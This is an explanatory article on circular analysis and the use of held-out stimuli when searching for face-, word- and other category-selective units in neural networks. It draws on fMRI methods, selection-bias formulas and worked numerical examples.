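# Held-out stimuli and circular analysis in the search for selective units in neural networks

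## What a selective unit is and how researchers look for one

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A unit is one element of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A selective unit responds more to one category of stimulus than to others, by some stated criterion. A face-selective unit, for example, produces large numbers for photographs of faces and small ones for photographs of most other things. Researchers have reported units selective for faces, places, bodies, written words and the number of items in a picture, and units in language models selective for sentences.

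Training, not a programmer, sets a network's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs), so researchers have to search a layer to find out whether it has face-selective units. The result depends on which images and criterion they use and how many units they test.

### Why one layer has tens of thousands of units

Much of the work on selective units concerns convolutional networks, which process images. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight and adds up the products. Most designs then replace a negative total with zero. The result is one activation. As Raman and Hosoya (2020) explain in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, the network applies the same filter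 across the whole image. Each filter therefore yields one activation at every position.

In this literature, a unit usually means one filter at one position, so networks have many units. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that researchers still use as a standard test case, applies 256 filters in its fifth layer at each point of a 13 × 13 grid, which makes 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report 650,000 units in the whole network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

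The 169 units that share a filter have the same weights and differ only in which patch of the image they cover, so 1,000 reported selective units in this layer could in principle come from as few as six filters.

### The localizer, a method from brain imaging

The usual way to search for selective units comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a stand-in for neural activity, in each of tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the human brain, responds more strongly to faces than to objects. It is in roughly the same place in nearly everyone, but its exact position varies, so a researcher cannot find it in a new person from coordinates alone. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to studying the Gulf Stream, whose course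 can shift by a hundred kilometres. Oceanographers first find the current by taking the water's temperature, then make the measurements they came for.

Researchers use a localizer, a set of stimuli in contrasting categories, to find voxels that respond more to one category than to the other. Comparing responses to faces and objects identifies face regions, and comparing responses to sentences and strings of non-words identifies language regions. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, locate 14 regions in 14 minutes of scanning. For each region, they select the 10% of voxels that show the contrast most strongly within the broad zone where that region normally lies.

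The method involved both finding the region and testing it. *How do functional localizers work?*, a guide from EvLab at MIT, describes scanning every participant on the localizer and on a separate task that tests a hypothesis about the region. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) credits the influence of the first paper on the fusiform face area more to this method than to the paper's findings.

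Neural networks suit the method well because researchers can record every unit for as many images as they like, and in a trained network the same image normally produces the same activation every time. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used the images from an fMRI localizer unchanged: 288 grayscale pictures for each of five categories (faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters) and 144 scrambled pictures.

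### One search, step by step

Raman and Hosoya used one of the simplest search methods. They wanted to compare convolutional networks with the face-processing areas of the macaque brain, so they first needed a population of face-selective units in each layer.

The researchers showed the network 50 frontal photographs of faces from a research database and 50 pictures of other objects from the web. They recorded each unit's activation for each image relative to its activation for a blank image. They counted a unit as face-selective if its average activation for the 50 faces was more than twice its average for the 50 objects. A unit averaging 0.9 for faces would pass if it averaged 0.4 for objects, but not if it averaged 0.6. The units that passed became the "face-selective population", and all the later experiments in the paper used only these units.

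Nearly every search follows this outline. What changes is the set of images and the rule for deciding that two averages differ enough.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and t-test

A fixed ratio such as two to one does not account for how much a unit's activation varies from picture to picture. An average over 50 faces depends on which 50 the researcher used, and even a unit with no general preference will average somewhat differently on any two sets of images. Many researchers therefore use a significance test.

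The test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the unit's average activation is the same for faces in general as for objects in general. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that such a difference would be rare if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

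A common choice is the two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by an estimate of how much that difference would vary from one draw of images to another:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations for the two categories, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (how widely the activations spread around each average), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. The unit that failed the two-to-one rule had averages of 0.9 and 0.6. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and each category has 50 images, the denominator is 0.1, so t = 3 and the p-value is about 0.003. This unit is face-selective by the usual cutoff of 0.05.

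The t-test treats the images as a random sample from their category. In a network, the choice of images is the main source of random variation, because there is no scanner noise or participant fatigue. Fifty frontal portraits from one database are not a random sample of all pictures of faces, so a p-value computed from them does not apply to profiles or crowds.

Other tests follow the same logic. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, compared activations for 50 faces and 50 places with a rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the activations and so is less affected by a few extreme values. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) instead recorded activations for 300 faces, 300 objects and 300 pictures of objects that look like faces, and kept units whose activations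 correlated with correct categorization at p < 0.05.

### Testing many units at once

At a cutoff of 0.05, a unit with no preference has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, which is tolerable when testing a single unit. But if none of the 43,264 units in AlexNet's fifth layer distinguished faces from objects, a researcher who tested them all would still expect about 2,163 to pass, and about 1,080 of those would have a higher average response to faces. These figures are averages over many possible draws of images. Units that share a filter tend to pass or fail together, so the count in any one search can be well above or below these averages.

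Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem, and brain-imaging researchers faced it first. Saxe and colleagues cite a database of publications from the previous five years in which 1,705 articles reported a p-value for a brain location. Of those articles, 49% reported only uncorrected p-values.

The crudest correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For the fifth layer, that gives 0.05 / 43,264, or roughly one in a million. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it also discards many units with a real, modest preference. Prince and colleagues and Mehrer and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the units declared selective.

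### Five claims about the units that pass

Researchers use the list of surviving units to support several different claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that selective units exist. Prince and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet only to give each photograph a distinct representation, without category labels, and found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. To support this claim, researchers need only show that more units pass the selectivity test than chance would produce, provided the images differ only in category.

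A claim about how many selective units a network has needs more care, because the count depends on the cutoff and the number of images. Mehrer and colleagues trained networks on two collections of photographs, the standard one and ecoset, a new one whose categories include man, woman and child. In the deepest layer of AlexNet, 9.3% of units were face-selective after training on the standard collection and 12.2% after training on ecoset. They applied the same images and the same test to both sets of networks, so the difference is more informative than either percentage. When researchers keep the top 10% of units, the number is not a finding because they chose it in advance.

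Prince and colleagues report an average t of 9.29 for face-selective units and 7.38 for body-selective ones. These values can be used to compare the strength of selectivity within a study that has equally many images per category, but t is otherwise an awkward measure of strength because it grows with the number of images. In the worked example, using 200 images per category instead of 50 would raise t from 3 to 6 with the averages unchanged. A small p-value also doesn't mean that the categories separate cleanly. If the activations of the unit in the worked example follow bell curves, a randomly chosen object will produce a higher activation than a randomly chosen face about a third of the time. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a far stricter standard from work on networks for short-term memory, in which every member of the preferred category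 had to produce a higher activation than every non-member. The paper also cautions that studies with different measures of selectivity are hard to compare.

A unit's response profile is its pattern of activation across many kinds of stimuli, including kinds not used in the search. A category label leaves much of this out. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) starts from the observation that category-selective cells in the brain also respond to some pictures outside their category that contain the right features. When Raman and Hosoya tested their network's face-selective units with mosaic-like cartoon faces, the units responded mainly to light-dark contrasts involving the forehead, the largest part of the cartoon, whereas most cells in one macaque face area respond to contrasts around the eyes and nose. Raman and Hosoya concede that some units in the lower layers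 may not deserve to be called face-selective, and may have met the standard criterion only because of particular statistics of face images.

Recording alone cannot settle the last claim, which is about what the units do for the network. Researchers have to intervene, usually by ablation, which means switching units off to see how behaviour changes. Prince and colleagues set the activations of all face-selective units to zero, measured the loss of accuracy on each of 1,000 image categories, and did the same for the units selective for scenes, bodies and words. The patterns of loss were almost uncorrelated, averaging 0.02 between pairs, so the four groups contribute to recognizing different things. However, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* cites a 2018 study in which units that scored high on one selectivity measure were not especially important to their network's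 performance.

### What rests on these claims

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the fusiform face area is specialized for faces from the start or becomes so through a lifetime of looking at them. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* outlines this dispute. Neural networks can help address the question in a way human subjects cannot, because a network with random weights has had no experience. Face-selective units in such a network would therefore suggest that selectivity can arise without learning. The argument fails if those units are false positives.

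Other researchers want to know whether a network resembles a brain, so they care most about the number of selective units and their response profiles. Prince and colleagues use the units they found to predict activity in the matching regions of human visual cortex, and argue from the result that the brain can develop such regions without a special mechanism for faces or words.

Researchers also use the localizer to find where in a model a function is carried out. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applies the images of Marvi and colleagues to Topo-Omni, a model that handles several kinds of input and whose units are arranged on a sheet, somewhat as cells are in the cortex. The paper selects the top 10% of units for each category and then changes their activity. Raising the activity of the face-selective units biased the model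 towards perceiving faces whatever the image showed, and suppressing it impaired the model's recognition of faces. The paper concludes that face recognition in the model depends on that cluster of units. Other researchers have applied the same approach to language models, using sentences and strings of non-words instead of faces and objects.

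## Why testing units on the stimuli that selected them misleads

A researcher who has found 40 face-selective units usually wants to know more about them, such as how strongly they prefer faces or how they respond to animals. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as a common order of work, in which researchers first locate the part of a system that a function engages and then map which features of the input it responds to. If they reuse the activations already recorded during the search, the units' scores will on average overstate their preference for faces, because the same images were used to select them. Even if no unit in a large layer prefers faces, the search will still find some that seem to.

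### What makes an analysis circular

The standard account of this error comes from brain imaging. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define circular analysis, or double dipping, as using the same data to select units (or voxels, or neurons) and to measure the property they were selected for. According to their paper, selection distorts a result when the reported statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis.

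The condition is met if, in a layer where no unit has any preference, learning that a unit passed the search would not change the value you expect for its reported statistic. If a researcher selects units by the difference between their average activations for faces and objects, then reports that difference for the same images, the analysis is circular because units passed by having a large difference on those images. Reporting the difference for a fresh sample of images is sound, because passing the search does not change the difference you expect from a unit without a preference. Selection that ignores the activations is also harmless. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of choosing a brain region by its anatomy, and the equivalent in a network would be to take every unit in the fifth layer.

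Using the same images twice is not always circular. A researcher might select units that respond strongly to faces and objects taken together, then test whether those units respond more to faces. If there are equally many images of each kind and the activations vary equally, selection inflates the mean responses to faces and objects by the same amount on average, so the difference between them stays unbiased. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that this balance is easy to upset, and they therefore place the burden of proof on the researcher who wants to reuse data. With 50 faces and 200 objects, for example, the mean for faces is noisier, so selection inflates it more, and the units appear to prefer faces even if they have no preference.

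The later paper *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses the term "circular analysis" more broadly, applying it to studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery. It calls the error that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described a circular analysis of noise, and only that narrower error is relevant here.

### Deriving the bias

A unit's true preference, δ, is the difference between its average activation over all faces and its average over all objects. Dividing δ by the standard deviation of the unit's activations within a category gives an effect size, d, which, unlike t, does not grow with the number of images.

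A researcher with 50 faces and 50 objects cannot observe δ. What they observe is

D = δ + e

where e is the error that comes from having those particular images. Over many draws of images, e averages zero, so for a unit chosen in advance D is right on average. Selection changes this. A unit passes if D is greater than some cutoff c, which is the same as saying that e is greater than c − δ. Units with a large positive error are more likely to pass, and units with a negative error are more likely to fail. Among the units that pass, the average of e is therefore above zero, and the average of D is above δ.

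If e follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the size of the bias has a formula:

average D among passing units = δ + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − δ) / s

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the right of a, which equals the share of such units that pass. Everything after δ is bias, which is always positive and is largest for units whose true preference is furthest below the cutoff.

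### Two cases with 50 faces and 50 objects

With 50 images in each category, s = √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. Suppose the researcher uses a one-sided cutoff of p = 0.001, which corresponds to z = 3.09, where z is the observed difference divided by its standard error (here D/0.2). A unit then passes if its observed d is above 0.62.

If a layer has 40,000 units, about as many as AlexNet's fifth, and none of them prefers faces, about 40 will still pass the selection test by chance. On the images used to select them, their average z will be about 3.37 and their average d about 0.67, a stronger apparent preference than in the earlier worked example (d = 0.6). If the researcher then shows the network 50 new faces and 50 new objects, the expected average d of the same 40 units is zero.

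Averaging the 40 units makes the false result look stronger. If the units are otherwise unrelated, averaging cancels most of the variation from image to image but none of the bias, and a t-test on the group's average activation would give a t of about 21. Real units are correlated, so t would be lower in practice but would still look like overwhelming evidence.

Suppose instead that the units do prefer faces, but only weakly, with a true d of 0.3. About 5.6% of them will pass, the ones with large positive errors. These units will show an average d of about 0.70 on the selection set and 0.30 on new images. They all do prefer faces, but the selection set makes their average preference look more than twice as strong as it is.

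| True d | Share of units that pass | Average d on the selection set | Average d on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 46% | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 97% | 1.01 | 1.0 |

Units with true preferences of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 have almost the same average preference on the selection set, because that average depends more on the cutoff than on the units. Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct this, because the size of the error depends on the true preference, which the researcher doesn't know. An observed average of 0.70 is too high by about 0.7 if the units have no preference and by 0.4 if they have a weak one. The bias almost vanishes when the true preference is well above the cutoff, as the last row shows.

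Using more images also reduces the bias. With 500 images per category instead of 50, about 40 of the 40,000 units without a preference would still pass, because the cutoff fixes that share. Their average d, however, would be only about 0.21.

### Where the error comes from in a network without noise

Kriegeskorte and colleagues write about noise in brain recordings, but a trained network normally has no such noise. One might therefore object that there is no noise for the selection to pick up, and that a unit that responded more to the faces in the stimulus set does respond more to faces.

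The choice of images introduces error. A unit's average response to 50 faces differs from its average response to all faces, and this difference is the stimulus sampling error. A unit with no preference for faces may still respond to something that happens to be common in those 50 photographs, such as a tilted head or a dark collar, and it will respond identically each time the same photographs are shown.

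Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the same issue for tests of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (V_items + V_repeats) / n

V_items is the variance in expected score across questions, V_repeats is the average variance in score when the model answers the same question repeatedly, and n is the number of questions. Asking each question K times divides V_repeats by K and leaves V_items unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, V_items is a third of the total variance, so repetition can remove at most two thirds of it.

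For a unit in a deterministic network, V_repeats is zero and all of the error is in V_items, so repeating the images can neither reduce the error nor reveal it. Researchers usually split fMRI data by scanner run, using odd-numbered runs for selection and even-numbered runs for measurement. The same pictures can appear in both because the noise is different each time. But in a network, a second run with the same pictures would be an exact copy of the first, and every false positive would appear to replicate perfectly.

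The objection holds for a very narrow claim. If a researcher says only that a unit responded more to these 50 photographs of faces than to these 50 photographs of objects, there is no sampling error. But few researchers want to claim only that. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two titles for an imaginary paper, one in which a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and one in which it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Nearly everyone would choose the second title, but the standard analysis supports only the first, because it treats the words as if they were the whole category.

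Westfall and colleagues reviewed 100 fMRI experiments and judged that 63 needed to generalize beyond their stimuli. When they reanalysed several datasets with a model that allows for differences between stimuli, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200% in most of them. In their simulations, the overstatement was worst with many participants and few stimuli, because adding participants gives a more precise measurement of the response to the same unrepresentative pictures. Training more networks and showing them all the same 50 faces has the same weakness, to the extent that the networks respond alike.

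The problem persists in newer work with richer stimuli. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* tested links between people's behaviour and the similarity of their brain activity while they watched films. When the analysis treated the eight films as a sample of possible films, a few brain regions showed consistent links, but most effects were specific to particular films.

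Stimulus sampling error and circular analysis are separate problems that compound each other. Sampling error alone can make a unit's measured selectivity too high or too low. Selecting the units that score highest keeps mainly the overestimates, so testing those units on the same stimuli overstates their selectivity.

### Evidence from random data

To find out how common circular analysis was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. In 57 of them (42%), they found at least one analysis that was not independent of the selection. Another 20 did not describe their methods well enough to tell. The survey does not show that the 57 papers were wrong, because, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues note, a paper's main claim may not have depended on the distorted analysis, and many of the distortions may have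 been small.

To show how large the distortion can be, they took fMRI recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select every voxel in the inferior temporal cortex that distinguished two conditions at p < 0.001. They then split the data, trained a classifier (a procedure that predicts the condition from the pattern of activity) on one half, and tested it on the other.

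The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy (chance was 50%). The researchers then replaced the recordings with random numbers, repeated every step and got equivalent results. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

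The analysis in this example looks careful because it has separate training and test sets, but the data were split only after the selection. The same problem arises if a researcher selects units with all of their images and then divides those images to train and test a classifier on the units.

In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 18,000 voxels and four conditions, A to D. They made a block of 100 voxels respond equally to A and B, and not at all to C and D. Then they searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, using a strict, properly corrected cutoff, and located the right block. Within the selected voxels they compared A with B, where the true difference was zero. Over 100 runs, this comparison was significant at the 0.05 level 20 times, when it should have been about 5, and at the 0.01 level 9 times, when it should have been about 1.

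This happens because a voxel with a positive error in condition A is more likely to pass a test of A against D, and the error remains when the researcher compares the same A data with another condition. Using new images for only one side of a comparison therefore doesn't remove all of the bias. The same would happen in a network with the 40 units without a preference from the earlier case. On average, half of their apparent d of 0.67 comes from a face average that is too high and half from an object average that is too low. If the researcher compares the same 50 face images with 50 new pictures of bodies, the units will seem to prefer faces to bodies by about 0.34.

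The fMRI simulation may understate the risk for networks. Brain-imaging researchers usually smooth their data and look for connected clusters of voxels, which limits how closely a selection can fit the noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect larger distortions when researchers choose scattered voxels one at a time and when there are more voxels to choose from. In most searches for selective units in networks, researchers choose scattered units from tens of thousands.

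### The 2009 dispute and the difference from multiple testing

The issue became a public argument in 2009 with Vul, Harris and colleagues' *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, which had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul and colleagues had noticed that many studies reported very strong correlations between brain activity and personality, in one case 0.96. Because neither fMRI nor personality questionnaires give perfectly repeatable measurements, they estimated that even a perfect underlying relationship should produce an observed correlation of no more than about 0.74.

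Vul and colleagues requested details about 55 articles and received them for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with a personality measure, and had then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated the procedure with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. With so few subjects, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 to pass a cutoff of p < 0.01, so any voxel that passes will appear strongly correlated. They also used the method to search 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, and found a set whose prices had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

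Several replies argued that researchers already solved the problem by correcting their cutoffs for the number of voxels tested. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and said it came down to two familiar points, that researchers must account for multiple tests and should report their methods better. They also distinguished inference about whether an effect exists from estimation of its size.

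Correcting for multiple comparisons across 40,000 units removes most of the false positives. The corrected cutoff is about one in a million (z = 4.71), so if the test's assumptions hold, passing it is good evidence that a unit prefers faces, even without further images. This is enough to support the claim that selective units exist. But the correction further inflates the apparent selectivity of the units that pass, because a unit now needs an observed d of at least 0.94. Units with a true d of 0.6 that pass will show an average d of about 1.02, compared with 0.77 under the looser cutoff.

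Lindquist and Gelman (2009), in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, reach the same conclusion about the brain-imaging studies. They write that, with a proper correction, researchers can still conclude that some voxels have a nonzero correlation, but the reported size of the correlation will be "radically inflated". They add that the inflation is worst in small studies, because noisier estimates produce larger numbers whatever the true effect.

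Testing the selected units again on the same images adds no evidence. If a unit was selected because it had p < 0.01, repeating the test will again give a p-value below 0.01. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that the repeated test mostly helps people forget that the original search involved thousands of tests. Forgetting this is more harmful when the search used a cutoff that wasn't corrected for multiple tests, because some or all of the selected units may then be false positives.

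In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and three colleagues, who had taken different positions in the debate, agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that inference from a circular analysis is never acceptable. They still disagreed about whether papers should print circular estimates at all. Kriegeskorte and Vul were against it. Nichols thought it acceptable if the paper labels the estimates clearly and a valid test has detected the effect, partly because a second group of subjects is expensive. That argument has much less force for neural networks, because another 100 photographs cost very little compared with scanning another 20 people.

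### Sorting units by their preferred stimulus

Circular analysis can also occur when the researcher keeps every unit. Researchers often describe a population of units by grouping them by the stimulus that activates each one most, then plotting each group's average response. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated 500 channels (a channel could be a neuron, a voxel or a unit) and gave each a random response to each of four conditions, so no channel had any real preference. They grouped the channels by the condition that produced each one's highest response, then averaged the responses in each group. Every group showed a clear peak at its own condition.

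A peak would appear even if all four responses were random, because every channel has a highest response. For four independent draws from the same bell curve, the highest is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the other three are about 0.34 below it. Averaging over a group shortens the error bars but doesn't remove the peak, because the sorting has lined up all the highest values in the same place. With about 125 channels in each group, the average peak is about 16 times its standard error, so a significance test would find it highly significant even if the responses were random.

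Another version of their simulation produces results that look even more like biological data. Neuroscientists often plot tuning curves, which show how a cell's response changes along a scale such as the angle of a line, and researchers plot number-selective units the same way. Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 channels random responses to seven conditions, then assigned each channel to the best match among seven smooth curves, each peaking at a different condition. The group averages formed seven smooth hills because the sorting had gathered random profiles that happened to rise and fall gradually.

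The sorting rule affects how much of the response curve's shape is suspect. If a researcher sorts units only by which stimulus gave the highest response, independent errors produce a peak with flat responses on either side. A gradual slope would need another explanation, such as neighbouring stimuli that look alike, but the height of the peak would still be inflated.

Sorting can also create a false difference between groups. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes an imaginary study of neurons before and after some manipulation. The population shows no change, so the researchers divide the neurons by their activity beforehand. The neurons that began with low activity now seem to increase, and those that began high seem to decrease. The first group was low partly because of an error in the initial measurement that does not recur in the later one. A researcher could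 make the same mistake in a network by grouping units by their activation for one set of face photographs and comparing that activation with their activation for another set. The group with the highest activations would tend to respond less to the second set, even if both sets were drawn at random from the same database.

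## How held-out stimuli are used, and what they cannot rule out

A researcher can avoid circular analysis by measuring units on a held-out set of stimuli that were not used to choose those units. Until a unit has been measured this way, passing the search makes it only a candidate unit. The held-out stimuli can come from the same collection as the selection set or from a different one, and this choice determines which errors the test can detect.

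### Splitting one collection in half

Suppose a researcher has 100 photographs of faces and 100 of objects. They assign 50 of each at random to the selection set and put the rest aside. They search the layer using only the selection set and list the units that pass. Then they show the network the other 100 images, measure each listed unit's preference again, and report only this second measurement.

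The split works because the 50 faces in one half are drawn separately from the 50 in the other, so a chance result in the selection half does not carry over to the held-out half. The 40 false positives from the earlier example would therefore average about zero in the held-out half. Each unit's held-out measurement still has a standard error of 0.2, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

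Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, point out a practical advantage of splitting. The researcher can choose units by any method, including browsing the activations and following a hunch, and then apply an ordinary test to the held-out data.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows how much a score can fall on held-out data. Robbani searched the 1,024 attention heads of the language model Mistral-7B, the components that carry information from one word to another, for heads where demographic groups with similar survey answers have similar representations. For groups defined by age and political party, the arrangement of groups in the best head had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey data. Robbani then chose the head using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, and separately chose it using three prompt wordings and scored it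 on a fourth. In these checks, the correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

*On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) notes that a single split is arbitrary. Another random split would give a somewhat different list of units, so Robbani repeated the split 200 times. For groups defined by religion and party, the head that scored best on the full data came first in only 87 of the 200 splits.

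### Cross-validation, and why each fold finds different units

Cross-validation lets a researcher use every image for both selection and testing, but never for both at once. With 50 faces and 50 objects, five-fold cross-validation works as follows:

1. Divide the images at random into five folds, each with 10 faces and 10 objects.
2. Set one fold aside and search for units using the other 40 faces and 40 objects.
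3. Measure the units that pass on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until each fold has served once as the test, then combine the five results.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher must redo the selection for every fold. Otherwise the test images influence the selection, as they did when a classifier appeared to succeed on random numbers.

The list of units will therefore change from fold to fold, even though any two selection sets share 30 of their 40 images per category. A unit with a true d of 0.3 that passes the same one-sided cutoff of p = 0.001 in one fold has only about a 42% chance of passing in another. A unit with a true d of 1.0 passes about 92% of the time in any fold, so most of the changes come from weak units and false positives.

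Cross-validation estimates how selective the units found by a search procedure typically are, rather than how selective one fixed set of units is. A researcher who wants to switch units off needs a fixed set, which they can select using all 50 images per category. The cross-validated figure is then a close but inexact estimate of that set's selectivity.

A list of units can also be unstable when the units predict well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) studied units that earlier work had linked to hallucination, which is when a language model states something false or unsupported. They trained a classifier to recognize hallucinated answers from the activations of 348,160 units in the model Gemma 3 4B. The method gives nearly every unit a weight of zero, and it kept between 4 and 10 units, depending on the question set. On held-out biomedical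 questions, the classifier rated a random hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one 97% of the time.

When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the search, the lists of chosen units changed considerably. The overlap between two lists (the number of units in both divided by the number in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. They attribute this to correlated units. Of the 22 units found across three question sets, 19 were correlated above 0.7 with at least one unit the search had left out, so the classifier could easily have used a substitute. Success on held-out questions shows that the chosen units carry information about hallucination, but not that they are the only units that do, or the best ones.

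### Cues that both halves share

A random split protects against an unlucky draw from a collection, but not against a fault in the collection. Suppose all 100 faces were photographed in a studio and all 100 objects in people's kitchens, so the face images are brighter by 1.5 standard deviations on average. A unit in an early layer responds only to brightness, and its activation rises by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation of brightness. Its d for faces in this collection is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

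Brightness here is a set-specific cue, a feature that separates the categories in one stimulus set but not in general. The unit will pass the search more than 99% of the time. It will also do well on the held-out half, with an expected t of about 6, because those faces came from the same studio. The table compares it with a false positive and a unit that truly prefers faces.

| Unit | Average d on the selection set, if it passes | Average d on the held-out half | Average d on a second set with matched brightness |
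|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds only to brightness | 1.20 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Prefers faces (true d = 1.0) | 1.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the objects in the second set were brighter than the faces, perhaps because they had white backgrounds, the brightness unit would seem selective for objects.

Such cues are common in real collections. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) recounts several cases. A model trained on only eight background pixels from each picture in PlantVillage, a collection of plant photographs, reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% by chance. Other networks could identify which hospital had produced a chest X-ray. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so this information influenced the networks' predictions of pneumonia.

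To detect a set-specific cue, researchers need an independently made stimulus set with different photographs, backgrounds and lighting. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested their candidate units on two such sets. One had colour pictures on white backgrounds. The other had black-and-white pictures on scrambled backgrounds, with controls for brightness and the area each object covered.

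A second set of stimuli can rule out a confounding cue only if it lacks that cue. If both sets show faces in a tight oval crop and objects at odd angles, a unit that responds to ovals will look selective for faces in both. Researchers have to think of the cues that might matter, and they can never be sure they have thought of them all.

Failure on a second set is also harder to interpret than failure on a held-out half. The unit may respond to a cue, or it may have a real but narrower preference, say for frontal portraits in colour. It therefore helps to test candidates on new images from the original collection as well. If a unit fails there, it was probably a false positive or its preference was too weak to detect. If it passes there but fails on the second set, the researcher can change the suspected cue directly, for example by darkening the original faces and measuring the activations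 again.

Researchers sometimes run a new search on the second set and compare the two lists of units. This doesn't test whether the units from the first search generalize, because two searches can find different units even when both sets of units generalize. Cavus and colleagues found four units in common between their lists for general trivia and biomedical questions, one between trivia and a set of web questions, and none between the biomedical and web questions. But a classifier trained on any one of the three question sets still did better than chance on each of the others.

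### Ways in which a split leaks

A split fails if information about the held-out images reaches the selection step, most obviously through near-duplicates. A face database often has several photographs of each person, and a random split will put some in each half. Suppose the 50 held-out faces show the same 50 people as the selection set, and half of the variation in a unit's activation comes from who is in the picture. The false positives from the earlier example would then keep an average d of about 0.17 on the held-out images instead of zero, even if all the objects were new.

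Text has the same problem. If a researcher builds sentences from templates such as "The nurse opened the door" and "The pilot opened the door", a random split puts versions of the same sentence in both halves. Researchers can avoid this by splitting by person, photo session or template, which keeps closely related stimuli in the same half. Robbani's test on a fourth prompt wording uses this kind of split.

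*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) describes an extreme case from research that decodes what people are looking at from electrical recordings of the brain. In some studies, participants saw each stimulus several times, and researchers trained and tested their models on responses to the same stimuli. Kilgallen and colleagues identified 16 publications with this problem and estimate that it inflated the models' accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42%.

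Another leak occurs when only one side of the comparison is new. If a researcher tests the units on 50 new faces but reuses the 50 objects from the search, about half of the bias remains, as in the earlier comparison with new pictures of bodies.

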